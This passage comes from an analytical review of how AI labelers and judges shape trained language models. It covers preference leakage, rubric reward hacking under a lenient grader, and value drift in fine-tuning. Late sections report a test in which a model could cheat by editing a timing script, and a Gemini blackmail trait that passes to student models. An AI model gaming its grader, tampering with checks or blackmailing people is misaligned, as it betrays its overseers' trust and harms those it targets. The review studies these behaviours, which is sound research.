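For most of their further tests, Li and colleagues used only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the Mistral pair with the most leakage. To test whether the leakage is inherited, they had these students write answers and trained fresh copies of Mistral on them. The new students kept most of whatever the evaluators favored, although they had never been trained on text by GPT-4o or Gemini. Their score was 19.3 percent when the answers were to the original prompts and 22.3 percent when they were to new ones, compared with 23.6 percent for the first generation.

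Leakage was weaker when models related to the teachers did the grading. The score was 8.9 percent with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as evaluators, and 2.8 percent with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The team attributes the decline to greater differences in design and training data. Weaker judgment could also lower the score, because an evaluator that can't tell two answers apart will split its votes about evenly, no matter which teacher it is related to.

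The team also mixed the teacher's answers with human-written text or with answers by many other models, so that 10 to 70 percent of the training data came from the teacher. Leakage rose with the teacher's share, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. Smaller students tended to show slightly more leakage. For example, the score was 26.8 percent for Llama 3 1B and 23.4 percent for Llama 3 8B. The team suggests that this is because small models mainly learn surface features that recur often. But the trend is loose, since the 3B model had the highest score among five sizes of Qwen 2.5.

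*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) looked for family favoritism in newer models and found no consistent sign of it. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 examples of coaching for trainee dental hygienists. The team trained student models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of these examples, then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol score the students on seven measures. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favored students of Claude, the scores it gave should have risen relative to GPT's as the students trained on more of Claude's text.

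Of the 14 combinations of student and measure, three changed significantly in the expected direction and six in the opposite direction. No measure changed as expected in both students. This is weak evidence against leakage, because every student had learned entirely from Claude's text and only the amount varied, so the comparison would have missed any favoritism that was already at full strength after 1,000 examples.

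### Imitating text or learning from labels

The comparison most relevant to AI labelers is between training methods. The 23.6 percent score comes from students that imitated GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers. For the DPO version, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral on instruction data they describe as human-written. They then had GPT-4o and Gemini label which of two answers was better for each prompt in a sample from UltraFeedback, and trained one student on each model's labels. The score fell to 5.2 percent, the average of 7.7 on Arena-Hard and 2.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0. When the team skipped training on the teachers' data and only put four of a teacher's answers in the prompt as examples, the score was −2.7 percent.

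The SFT and DPO conditions differed in more than the training method. The SFT students started from the pretrained model and trained on different answers, one set from each teacher. The DPO students had the same first stage, and if both labelers judged the same pairs, they also trained on the same answers, with labels that differed only where GPT-4o and Gemini disagreed. If the labelers agreed on 80 percent of the pairs, for example, only the other 20 percent could have made the students different.

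The low score may also mean that DPO had little effect on the students. Two students that barely changed would write almost identical answers. Both evaluators would then split their votes about evenly, and the score would be near zero however biased the labels had been. The team used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data for both methods, but the methods have different losses, so the same settings could change the students by different amounts. The comparison includes no measure of how much DPO changed the students.

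The labels produced about a fifth as much leakage as the text did, but this ratio applies to these particular recipes. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the DPO score of 2.7 percent is about as large as the change caused by rewording the instructions for GPT-4o and Llama, a pair with no clear leakage. DPO would probably produce more leakage if the pairs contained the labeler's own answers, as they did in some of Sharma and colleagues' experiments, because the student would then also learn from the labeler's text.

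The paper doesn't specify who wrote the answers in the DPO pairs. If neither labeler wrote them, and both labeled the same pairs, the comparison nearly isolates the labeler's effect and lacks only an unrelated evaluator.

Another experiment separates labels from the written explanations that often come with them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained one copy of Mistral 7B to imitate GPT-4's judgments, including its written feedback, and another to imitate GPT-3.5's. They then had both copies judge pairs of answers, one deliberately flawed and written by GPT-4, the other better and written by another model. Both copies usually chose the flawed answer, and the copy trained on GPT-4's judgments did so more often. It chose the better answer 18.2 percent of the time with one training dataset and 25.3 percent with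 another, compared with 26.9 and 31.4 percent for the copy trained on GPT-3.5's judgments.

The team then kept only the training examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had given the same label, so that only the feedback differed. The difference between the copies shrank from 8.7 to 5.0 points with one dataset but grew from 6.1 to 7.3 with the other. The team concludes that labels and feedback both contribute to the bias. The results clearly support this for the feedback, but only one of the two datasets suggests that the labels contribute.

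### How evaluators favor students they can't identify

An evaluator could favor its student because it recognizes the student's writing as derived from its own. Li and colleagues tested this by asking evaluators whether an answer came from a model trained on their data. When shown one answer at a time, the evaluators were right 41 to 53 percent of the time. When choosing between two answers, GPT-4o was right 52.0 percent of the time, Gemini 44.2 percent and Llama 29.8 percent. Li and colleagues treat all these results as roughly chance, although Llama's figure is low enough to suggest that it could distinguish the two answers but tended to pick the wrong one.

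The students' answers did differ in ways that a much simpler model could detect. The team trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 80 percent of the answers. It then identified which of three students had written each of the remaining answers with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent by chance. An evaluator may well respond to the same features without connecting them to its own writing.

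To find out which features matter, the team had Qwen3-8B rewrite the answers before grading, changing the style, format or wording while keeping the content. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as an evaluator in this test because the older model was no longer available. The figures are leakage scores in percent.

| Answers graded | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
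| Original | 17.5 | 18.8 | 2.3 |
| Style rewritten | 9.0 | 14.6 | 3.3 |
| Format rewritten | 9.8 | 14.5 | 1.9 |
| Wording rewritten | 11.2 | 18.2 | 2.4 |

Rewriting the style or format cut the leakage score nearly in half for the GPT and Gemini pair, but by less than a quarter for the Llama and Gemini pair. Part of the reduction may have come from the fact that one model did all the rewriting, which would make the answers more alike whatever feature it was told to change. The remaining leakage could come from features that the rewriting missed or from the content itself. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions, which have definite answers, and higher on writing and programming.

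*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence than earlier studies that familiarity plays a part. Evaluators from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers by models from every pair of these families, and no evaluator graded its own answers. Each family received between 3.4 (Llama) and 8.4 (Gemma) points more support from its own evaluator than from the other three. Like the leakage score, this comparison holds the answers fixed and changes the evaluator. The paper shows that the more obvious method, checking whether an evaluator prefers its own family to the others, mostly measures which family writes better answers.

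Text from their own family was also more predictable to the evaluators, which gave each successive piece a typical probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured family preference by 61 percent. This result is a correlation and involves no students trained on another model's answers. But a student that imitates its teacher presumably also writes text that the teacher can easily predict, which could lead the teacher to prefer that text without recognizing it.

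Evaluators can also favor related models when checking specific criteria. On the coding benchmark that Pombal and colleagues used, GPT-5 wrongly passed failed answers from related models at 11.9 times the rate it did for unrelated models. On medical answers, by contrast, the two Llama evaluators were less lenient toward their own family than toward others.

### Leaderboards and corrections

The evidence that preference leakage distorts public leaderboards is thin. Li and colleagues compared the rankings of about 40 models that appear on both AlpacaEval 2.0, where a preview version of GPT-4 is the evaluator, and LMArena, where people vote. GPT-4 Preview ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. The 7B, 13B and 33B versions of Vicuna, a model trained on GPT-series output, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher, a total of four places across three closely related models. They don't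 report how far unrelated models typically move between the two lists, and people and GPT-4 disagree for many reasons besides leakage.

Vicuna is also distantly related to its evaluator. Its makers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT before GPT-4 Preview came out. When evaluators from an older series graded the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was only 2.8 percent.

In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks for AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while the other two evaluators ranked Luna fourth. The design can't separate favoritism from a real disagreement about quality, and *K-Bench* calls Luna's combined ranking its least trustworthy result.

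Li and colleagues also tried to correct the bias, using pairs of answers with human labels. They defined error bias as the difference between two error rates. Suppose that in 100 pairs, people preferred the answer GPT-4 is suspected of favoring, and GPT-4 wrongly rejected it in 12. In another 100 pairs, people preferred the other answer, and GPT-4 wrongly chose the suspect one in 30. The error bias is 30% − 12%, or 18 percentage points.

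The actual figure was 17.8 before any correction. Telling GPT-4 to be impartial raised it slightly to 18.3, and paraphrasing raised it to 18.7. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6. A single overall adjustment to GPT-4's preferences made it worse, at 20.7. The best method, contextual calibration, lowered it to 7.3 by using held-out examples to estimate the bias separately for different kinds of comparison.

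It isn't clear how much of this is preference leakage, because the main text and the appendix describe the pairs differently. In the main text, one answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. In the appendix, one answer came from GPT-4 and the other from its student, in which case the measure would capture GPT-4's preference for its own answers over its student's.

Many researchers now avoid related evaluators. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) excludes the families of both the teacher and the student from its evaluators. It also grades summaries against the original article, because grading them against the teacher's summary would reward imitation. *CoEval* (2026) drops any evaluator made by the same company as the model under test, although this made no difference to its results. Complete independence is harder to achieve. *Mitigating Preference Leakage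 via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) keeps its labeler and evaluator separate but acknowledges that their underlying models, Yi 1.5 and Llama 3, probably learned from some of the same web text.

Using several evaluators can at least show whether a conclusion depends on one of them. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), eight evaluators graded the same student answers, and all ranked three training methods in the same order.

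### When the labeler is also the evaluator

Preference leakage concerns students trained on a teacher's text, but a model might also inflate the grades of students whose training data it labeled. *QUBRIC* (2026) includes a useful test of this. Its developers trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning on the same prompts and rubrics, changing only the model that scored the answers. One of these labelers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded all the finished students.

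| Labeler | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Legal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

When Sonnet graded the trained students, its own student scored lowest on Arena-Hard and tied for lowest on legal tasks. The differences are small and may be due to chance. Sonnet had also rewarded longer answers during training, so more of its student's answers reached the length limit, which may have lowered their grades.

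*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) reports a similar result with DPO. The student wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a labeler picked the best and worst through a knockout tournament. GPT-4o then graded the trained students and scored the one trained on labels from the team's own 32B model higher than the one trained on GPT-4o's labels. Neither this test nor QUBRIC's included an unrelated evaluator for comparison, so better judgments from the other labelers could have hidden a small advantage for the evaluator's own student.

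Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made that comparison and found large inflation when the labeler was weak. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B to check its answers against rubrics. At regular intervals, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

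The scores GPT-4o-mini gave rose sharply during training, while the panel's rose much less and then leveled off. Among criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just started to mark as satisfied, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B as the labeler, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and didn't trend upward.

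GPT-4o-mini often accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, or gave credit for something an answer had merely implied, and training rewarded the student for such answers. These errors can explain GPT-4o-mini's inflated scores without any preference for its own writing. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the student trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

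If the labeler were equally lenient throughout training, its scores and the panel's would rise together, so constant leniency can't explain a growing gap between them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses such a gap to detect such exploitation, grading the student every 20 training steps with both its labeler and a stronger evaluator from another model family.

Gains don't always shrink under an unrelated evaluator. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used scores from evaluators in one model family to improve an agent's prompt, without training the model. On 12 test tasks, the agent's score rose by 0.069 when those evaluators graded it and by 0.129 when Claude Opus 4.8 did.

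A new evaluator can also miss a problem if it uses the same rubric as the labeler. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with a strong labeler, evaluators using the rubrics preferred the trained student, while evaluators without them preferred the model from before training. The student's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

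## Following values through ordinary training

A student's win rate doesn't show whether training has made it more supportive of immigration or more likely to refuse requests. To find out, some researchers audit preference datasets to see which features of an answer the labels reward. Others ask a student the same questions at many points in training and record when its answers change.

### What people and GPT-4 reward in the same answers

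Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, present a tool that checks preference labels for 40 traits, such as verbosity, politeness and agreement with the user. For each pair of answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides which one shows a trait more, or that the trait doesn't separate them. The tool then compares these decisions with the labels and computes

strength = (2a − 1) × r,

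where r is the share of pairs that the trait separates, and a is the share of those in which the labeler chose the answer with more of the trait. If one answer is more verbose in 80 percent of pairs, and the labeler picks it in 70 percent of those, the strength of verbosity is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. A strength of 0 means that the trait says nothing about the labels, and a negative value means that the labeler tends to avoid it.

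The most useful comparison comes from MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labeled the same 10,000 or so pairs. The table shows the five traits on which the labelers differed most. The human columns have two numbers because the researchers split each group's labels into two sets.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
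| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

All the labelers leaned in the same directions, the experts least and GPT-4 Turbo most. Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo and the non-experts may follow simpler rules than the experts do. Random error could produce much the same pattern, because picking at random some of the time shrinks all of a labeler's scores toward zero in the same proportion. But noise alone doesn't explain why GPT-4 Turbo's scores are about a third higher than the non-experts' for formal language and a quarter higher for bold and italics, when the two groups' scores for verbosity and concision are almost identical. GPT-4 Turbo seems to favor formal, heavily formatted answers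 more than the non-experts do, although the gap for formality may partly reflect agreement between two AI models about what counts as formal.

The scores are correlations, and the traits overlap, since long answers also tend to have more formatting. The scores also depend on how Gemini judged the answers. When two of the researchers judged 101 pairs themselves, Gemini's judgments matched theirs 95 percent of the time on which answer was more verbose, but only 64 percent of the time on which was more factually correct. The tool is therefore a weak measure of how strongly each labeler rewards accuracy.

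None of the five traits in the table is a moral or political value. On the other 35, which include agreeing with the user and raising ethical considerations, no two sets of labels differed by more than about 0.06. That is mildly reassuring about using GPT-4 Turbo in place of people, at least on everyday prompts. But none of the 40 traits is a stance on a political question, so the audit could have missed a difference there.

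### A labeler can only choose between the answers it gets

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its labels express. A dataset can measure a preference only if the two answers in a pair differ in the relevant way. If both answers in every pair take a secular view of life, the labels can't show a preference between secular and traditional values, whoever the labeler is.

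Their method finds traits without a list chosen in advance. It converts each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning and subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes complicated data with a few recurring features, then learns 32 features of these differences, about four of which are active in any one pair. A language model names each feature after reading examples, and a regression estimates how many points an answer's win rate gains or loses when it has the feature, with length held constant. Averaged over five of the study's seven datasets, the features recover 67 percent of a trained reward model's advantage over chance in predicting labels. For HH-RLHF the figure is only 30 percent, so the features miss most of what guided those workers' choices.

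What each dataset could measure depended heavily on how its answers were produced. In two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, 21 models wrote the answers, which differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differed on features including tradition, social justice and environmental sustainability. A labeler with strong views on tradition would have far more opportunity to express them in Community Alignment than in PRISM.

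The datasets differ in how they treat refusals. When visitors voted on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, and in many of these cases the user had asked for sexual or otherwise harmful content. In HH-RLHF, whose labels cover harmlessness as well as helpfulness, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. The audit also covers the Tülu 3 mixture, whose answers GPT-4o scored. The largest effects there concern quality and form. Fluent language gained 43 points, a minimal reply lost 34, and talking about being an AI lost 20. Fulfilling a request that broke content rules, instead of refusing it, gained an estimated 10. GPT-4o may have scored refusals as failures to follow instructions, but the refusals may also have come from weaker writers and been worse in other ways.

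Labels can also teach a value that the labelers don't hold. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, even though 75 percent of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. In one example, a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer urged them to rent or buy second-hand. The annotators were probably rejecting an irrelevant lecture, but a reward model trained on such pairs could learn to mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it.

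Movva and colleagues also found that changing a small number of labels can change which answers a reward model scores highest. They took the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and reversed up to 1,000 of the labels without changing the text. A reward model trained with the original labels picked the right answer in 8.9 percent of safety tests, well below the 25 percent expected by chance. With 1,000 labels reversed, it picked the right answer in 46.2 percent, and its other scores didn't measurably fall. The researchers did not train a student with this reward model.

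### Stances form during supervised fine-tuning

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed student models through SFT and then preference training. They took the questions that people in 75 countries had asked in PRISM, removed the purely factual ones, and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, the death penalty and climate action. One of the 550 questions is whether to close the gates and stop immigration.

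At each checkpoint, the student answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the team averaged these probabilities over all the answers on a topic. If the average for supporting immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45 during a stage of training, the drift is +0.15. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92 percent of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same stance as GPT-4o in 93 percent of 25,000 cases, so the results don't depend on which model classified the answers.

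One copy of each pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 model, ranging from 3 to 8 billion parameters, was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Another was trained on Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers written by an older OpenAI model. The 3-billion-parameter Llama became much more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat. Its neutrality rose by 0.38, mostly in the first 9 percent of training. With Alpaca, its neutrality barely changed and its support for immigration rose by 0.15.

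Both results match the stances in the training text. Among WildChat conversations on similar subjects, 72 percent were neutral, and of the 500 neutral ones the team checked, 62 percent were refusals rather than balanced answers. In Alpaca, 67 percent were supportive. People had collected both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, yet each student took on the stance of the teacher model that had written its answers, with no labeler involved.

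### How small is a "minimal" drift?

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the students on UltraFeedback, with its AI labels, or on an equally large sample of HH-RLHF, with human ones. They compared three methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has long been the standard algorithm for reinforcement learning against a reward model, and DPO does without one. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also drops DPO's comparison with the starting point and minimizes

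−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ ),

where |y| is an answer's length and γ is a margin by which the chosen answer should lead.

The paper concludes that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift" and that DPO moves the student slightly more than the other two methods. Its figures for UltraFeedback don't fit either conclusion well. The table gives the change in each stance.

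| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Immigration | Oppose | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
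| Climate action | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

Support for climate action rose by 0.27 with SimPO and by 0.20 with PPO. Both increases are larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration from training on Alpaca, which the paper presents as a clear effect of SFT. No change under DPO exceeds 0.13. The changes under these three methods are smaller than the largest changes during SFT, but "minimal" isn't a fair summary of them.

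Neutrality fell on all three topics under every method. If these figures come from the Llama student trained on WildChat, as the paper's other examples at this stage do, fewer refusals may explain the drop. That student had learned to refuse many sensitive questions, while UltraFeedback's labels reward helpful, complete answers. When a student answers instead of refusing, its answer will often count as a stance. The labels could therefore have changed the student's apparent values without GPT-4 having favored any opinion. The labels also don't fully determine the direction of the change. Under PPO and SimPO, the lost neutrality turned almost entirely into support, while under DPO it turned mostly into opposition on immigration and climate.

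Comparing UltraFeedback with HH-RLHF doesn't isolate the effect of AI versus human labels, because the datasets also have different prompts and answers. The paper gives figures like those in the table only for UltraFeedback. For HH-RLHF, it reports that stances stayed stable and shows curves for abortion, which was also the topic where stances moved least under PPO and SimPO with UltraFeedback.

Part of the contrast between SFT and preference training also comes from the learning rate, which controls the size of each update and was 40 times higher in SFT than in PPO and SimPO. Low learning rates are normal for preference training, so the contrast is realistic, but it doesn't show that preference labels inherently have a weak effect.

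### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small drift to the data. For each pair on a relevant subject, they measured the value gap, which is the distance between the stances of the chosen and rejected answers:

gap = √[ (s⁺ − s⁻)² + (n⁺ − n⁻)² + (o⁺ − o⁻)² ],

where s, n and o are the probabilities that an answer supports, stays neutral or opposes. If one answer is certainly supportive and the other certainly opposed, the gap is √2, or about 1.41. If both are mostly neutral, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for one and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for the other, it is 0.14. In most pairs from both datasets the gap was very small, and the answers differed mainly in length, tone and style.

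A small gap limits what a model can learn about values from the labels, but it doesn't guarantee a small effect, because this measure doesn't include the direction of the differences. Small differences add up when they always favor the same side. For example, Geng and colleagues rewarded three bold headings over two, and the student model wrote 81. Even large differences roughly cancel if they favor support in half the pairs and opposition in the other half.

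To test what labels can do when the paired answers express opposing values, the team took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF on the 11 topics and had Qwen2.5-72B answer each one twice, once as a firm supporter and once as a firm opponent. One version of the dataset marks every supportive answer as chosen, and the other marks every opposing answer as chosen. Both versions contain the same text, so any difference between the two students trained on them comes from the labels. A rule assigned these labels, so they don't reflect any AI labeler's actual preferences.

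The table shows how far the Llama student trained on WildChat moved toward the stance that the labels favored.

| Topic | Favored stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
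| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

With DPO, the labels could turn a mostly neutral student into one that almost always supported abortion or one that almost always opposed it. This is the paper's clearest evidence that preference labels can change a model's values, including stances set by SFT.

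The other two columns fit the value-gap explanation less well, because the size of the gap alone doesn't predict the drift. SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.15 when every label favored it, but by 0.18 with ordinary UltraFeedback data. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.05 with the deliberate gap and by 0.20 without it. If both sets of figures come from the same student, ordinary data with hardly any value gap sometimes moved it more than data designed to move it. UltraFeedback has over six times as many pairs, so training has longer to act, and a general push away from refusals may matter more than a few thousand opinionated answers.

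### What the algorithm explains and what it doesn't

The paper concludes that, with the same labels, PPO preserves the stances from SFT, DPO amplifies the favored stance, and SimPO produces modest changes. But the learning rate for DPO was 20 times higher than for PPO and SimPO, so it is unclear whether DPO moved the student so far because of its loss or because of its larger updates. A developer might well see similar results in practice, since these settings follow earlier recommendations for each method.

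PPO's apparent tendency to change values only slightly also depends on the earlier SFT. For students trained on Alpaca, the paper reports that PPO with opposing labels raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54 and to climate action by 0.42. DPO raised opposition by only 0.31 and 0.11, respectively. The paper prints the same magnitudes for Llama and Qwen, probably because of a copying error, so it isn't clear which student they describe.

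Bhatia and colleagues also argue that DPO strengthens a stance the student already leans toward but only partly establishes one it rarely takes. The results for Qwen with WildChat mostly fit this claim, since labels favoring support had the larger effect on 9 of the 11 topics. The results for Llama with WildChat do not, because labels favoring opposition had the larger effect on 6 topics and the shift of 0.90 on abortion was nearly complete.

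The DPO formula gives a reason to expect this pattern. It only rescales the student's old probabilities, so a rare answer needs a larger boost to become common. Suppose a student supports a policy 30 percent of the time and opposes it 2 percent of the time, and training multiplies the weight of the favored stance by 10. Support would rise from 30 to 81 percent if the labels favored it, while opposition would rise from 2 to only 17 percent if they favored that instead. A large enough factor would make the favored stance dominant in either case, which may be what happened to Llama on abortion.

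The paper says that a smaller β, which sets how strongly DPO ties the student to its starting point, keeps the student closer to that point and that a larger β allows bigger changes. The usual reading is the opposite, and it follows from the DPO loss printed in the paper. For the student's implied rewards to give a label a probability of 0.9, β times the difference between the two log ratios has to reach log 9, or about 2.2. With β = 1, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's must grow by a factor of 9. With β = 0.1, it must grow by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, though this is a modest change per word for answers hundreds of words long. A smaller β therefore lets the student drift much further before the loss levels off. The paper describes β correctly for PPO, where it says that a large value holds the student in place.

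Bhatia and colleagues report that an experiment with several values of β supported their account of DPO. Such a result is possible because β also multiplies the size of each update, so a small β can slow a short training run. But Adam, the usual optimizer, largely cancels this effect by rescaling updates, and a slow start doesn't mean that the student is held closer to its starting point. Bhatia and colleagues may also have confused two definitions of β. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward by β instead of dividing by it, so a smaller β does keep the student closer.

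### Gemini before and after reinforcement learning

The student models in *Value Drifts* are small, and their training is simple by the standards of a large company. A 2026 research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team offers similar evidence from much larger models. The team put the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash through only the SFT stage of Gemini's training, then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through the later stages, including reinforcement learning.

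The tests covered decisions in alignment dilemmas, signs that a model knew it was being tested, refusals of harmless prompts and unsafe answers to harmful ones. In a coding task, the model had to speed up a program and could cheat by editing the timing script without permission. The team also ran automatic checks for problem behaviors on answers to 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The SFT-only and released models scored very similarly throughout. The team had not expected this, and concluded that pretraining and SFT together seem to cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties.

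They don't extend the claim to other companies' models, and they say it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. They also warn that many of the behaviors their automatic checks flagged in the user data are probably false alarms. Similar scores show that SFT is enough to produce these properties, but they don't rule out an influence from later training. Reinforcement learning might have changed things the tests didn't cover, or raised the same score in some situations and lowered it in others.

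Even where the later stages add little, a labeler may have influenced the model earlier. Companies often take SFT answers from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning, and training on those answers can pass on what that model learned from its labels. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind's team found that Gemini's habits do pass from one model to another this way. They looked at three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT: expressing distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubting that the year was really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They then trained the pretrained Flash model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, varying only the source of the answers.

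The student kept doubting the date and blackmailing when it was trained on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro. It largely did neither when trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models, and answers by the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 had a similar effect. Distress depended much less on which model wrote the answers to the Olmo prompts, and fell in every case.

The team also traced the date confusion to 734 prompts where one of the answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not, apparently because Gemini's other answers were enough to transmit it. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to roleplay. An audit that removes the obvious examples of a trait can therefore leave the trait in place.

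### Values from the reward model's own base

When training uses a reward model, the student's values can also come from the language model that the reward model was built from. Christian and colleagues show that a reward model keeps some of that original model's leanings. They tested ten leading open reward models, all built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. For prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they scored every entry in each model's vocabulary as a possible answer.

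They sorted the results using psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "capability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". Half of the 54 versions of the prompt asked for the best thing and half for the worst. When asked for the best, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when they were asked for the worst. For the question about the greatest thing, the ten highest-scoring answers from a Gemma-based model included, on average, five communion words and no agency words, while those from a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

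Differences in preference data can't fully explain this. One developer trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same preference data, and the Llama-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom" while the Gemma-based one gave them to versions of "Love". The difference was also there before any reward training, since both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained models already gave higher probabilities to the corresponding words.

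To compare two language models directly, Christian and colleagues use the idea behind DPO, that a difference in log probabilities can be read as a reward. If Gemma gives a word the probability p and Llama gives it q, the implied reward for turning Gemma into Llama is proportional to log q − log p. On its own this number is dominated by junk. A fragment with a probability of one in a trillion under one model and one in a billion under the other gets a high score, though neither model would ever write it. They therefore weight the difference by the average probability:

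score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

For a word with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the score is 0.3 × 1.61, or 0.48, while the junk fragment's score is practically zero. For the small Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" had the highest score in the shared vocabulary, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to widen as the models got larger.

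The most direct evidence comes from reward models that the team trained from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the difference between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed the same. In other runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data narrowed the difference further, and the models became close only at about 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned toward communion even more than Gemma's did, and still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models were far apart even after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team's training method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

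The labels in these runs were identical, so the remaining difference can't have come from the labeler. It probably persists because ordinary preference pairs provide little evidence about whether freedom is better than love. On questions the labels don't settle, a reward model's scores depend only on its earlier training. That would also explain why more labels helped only gradually.

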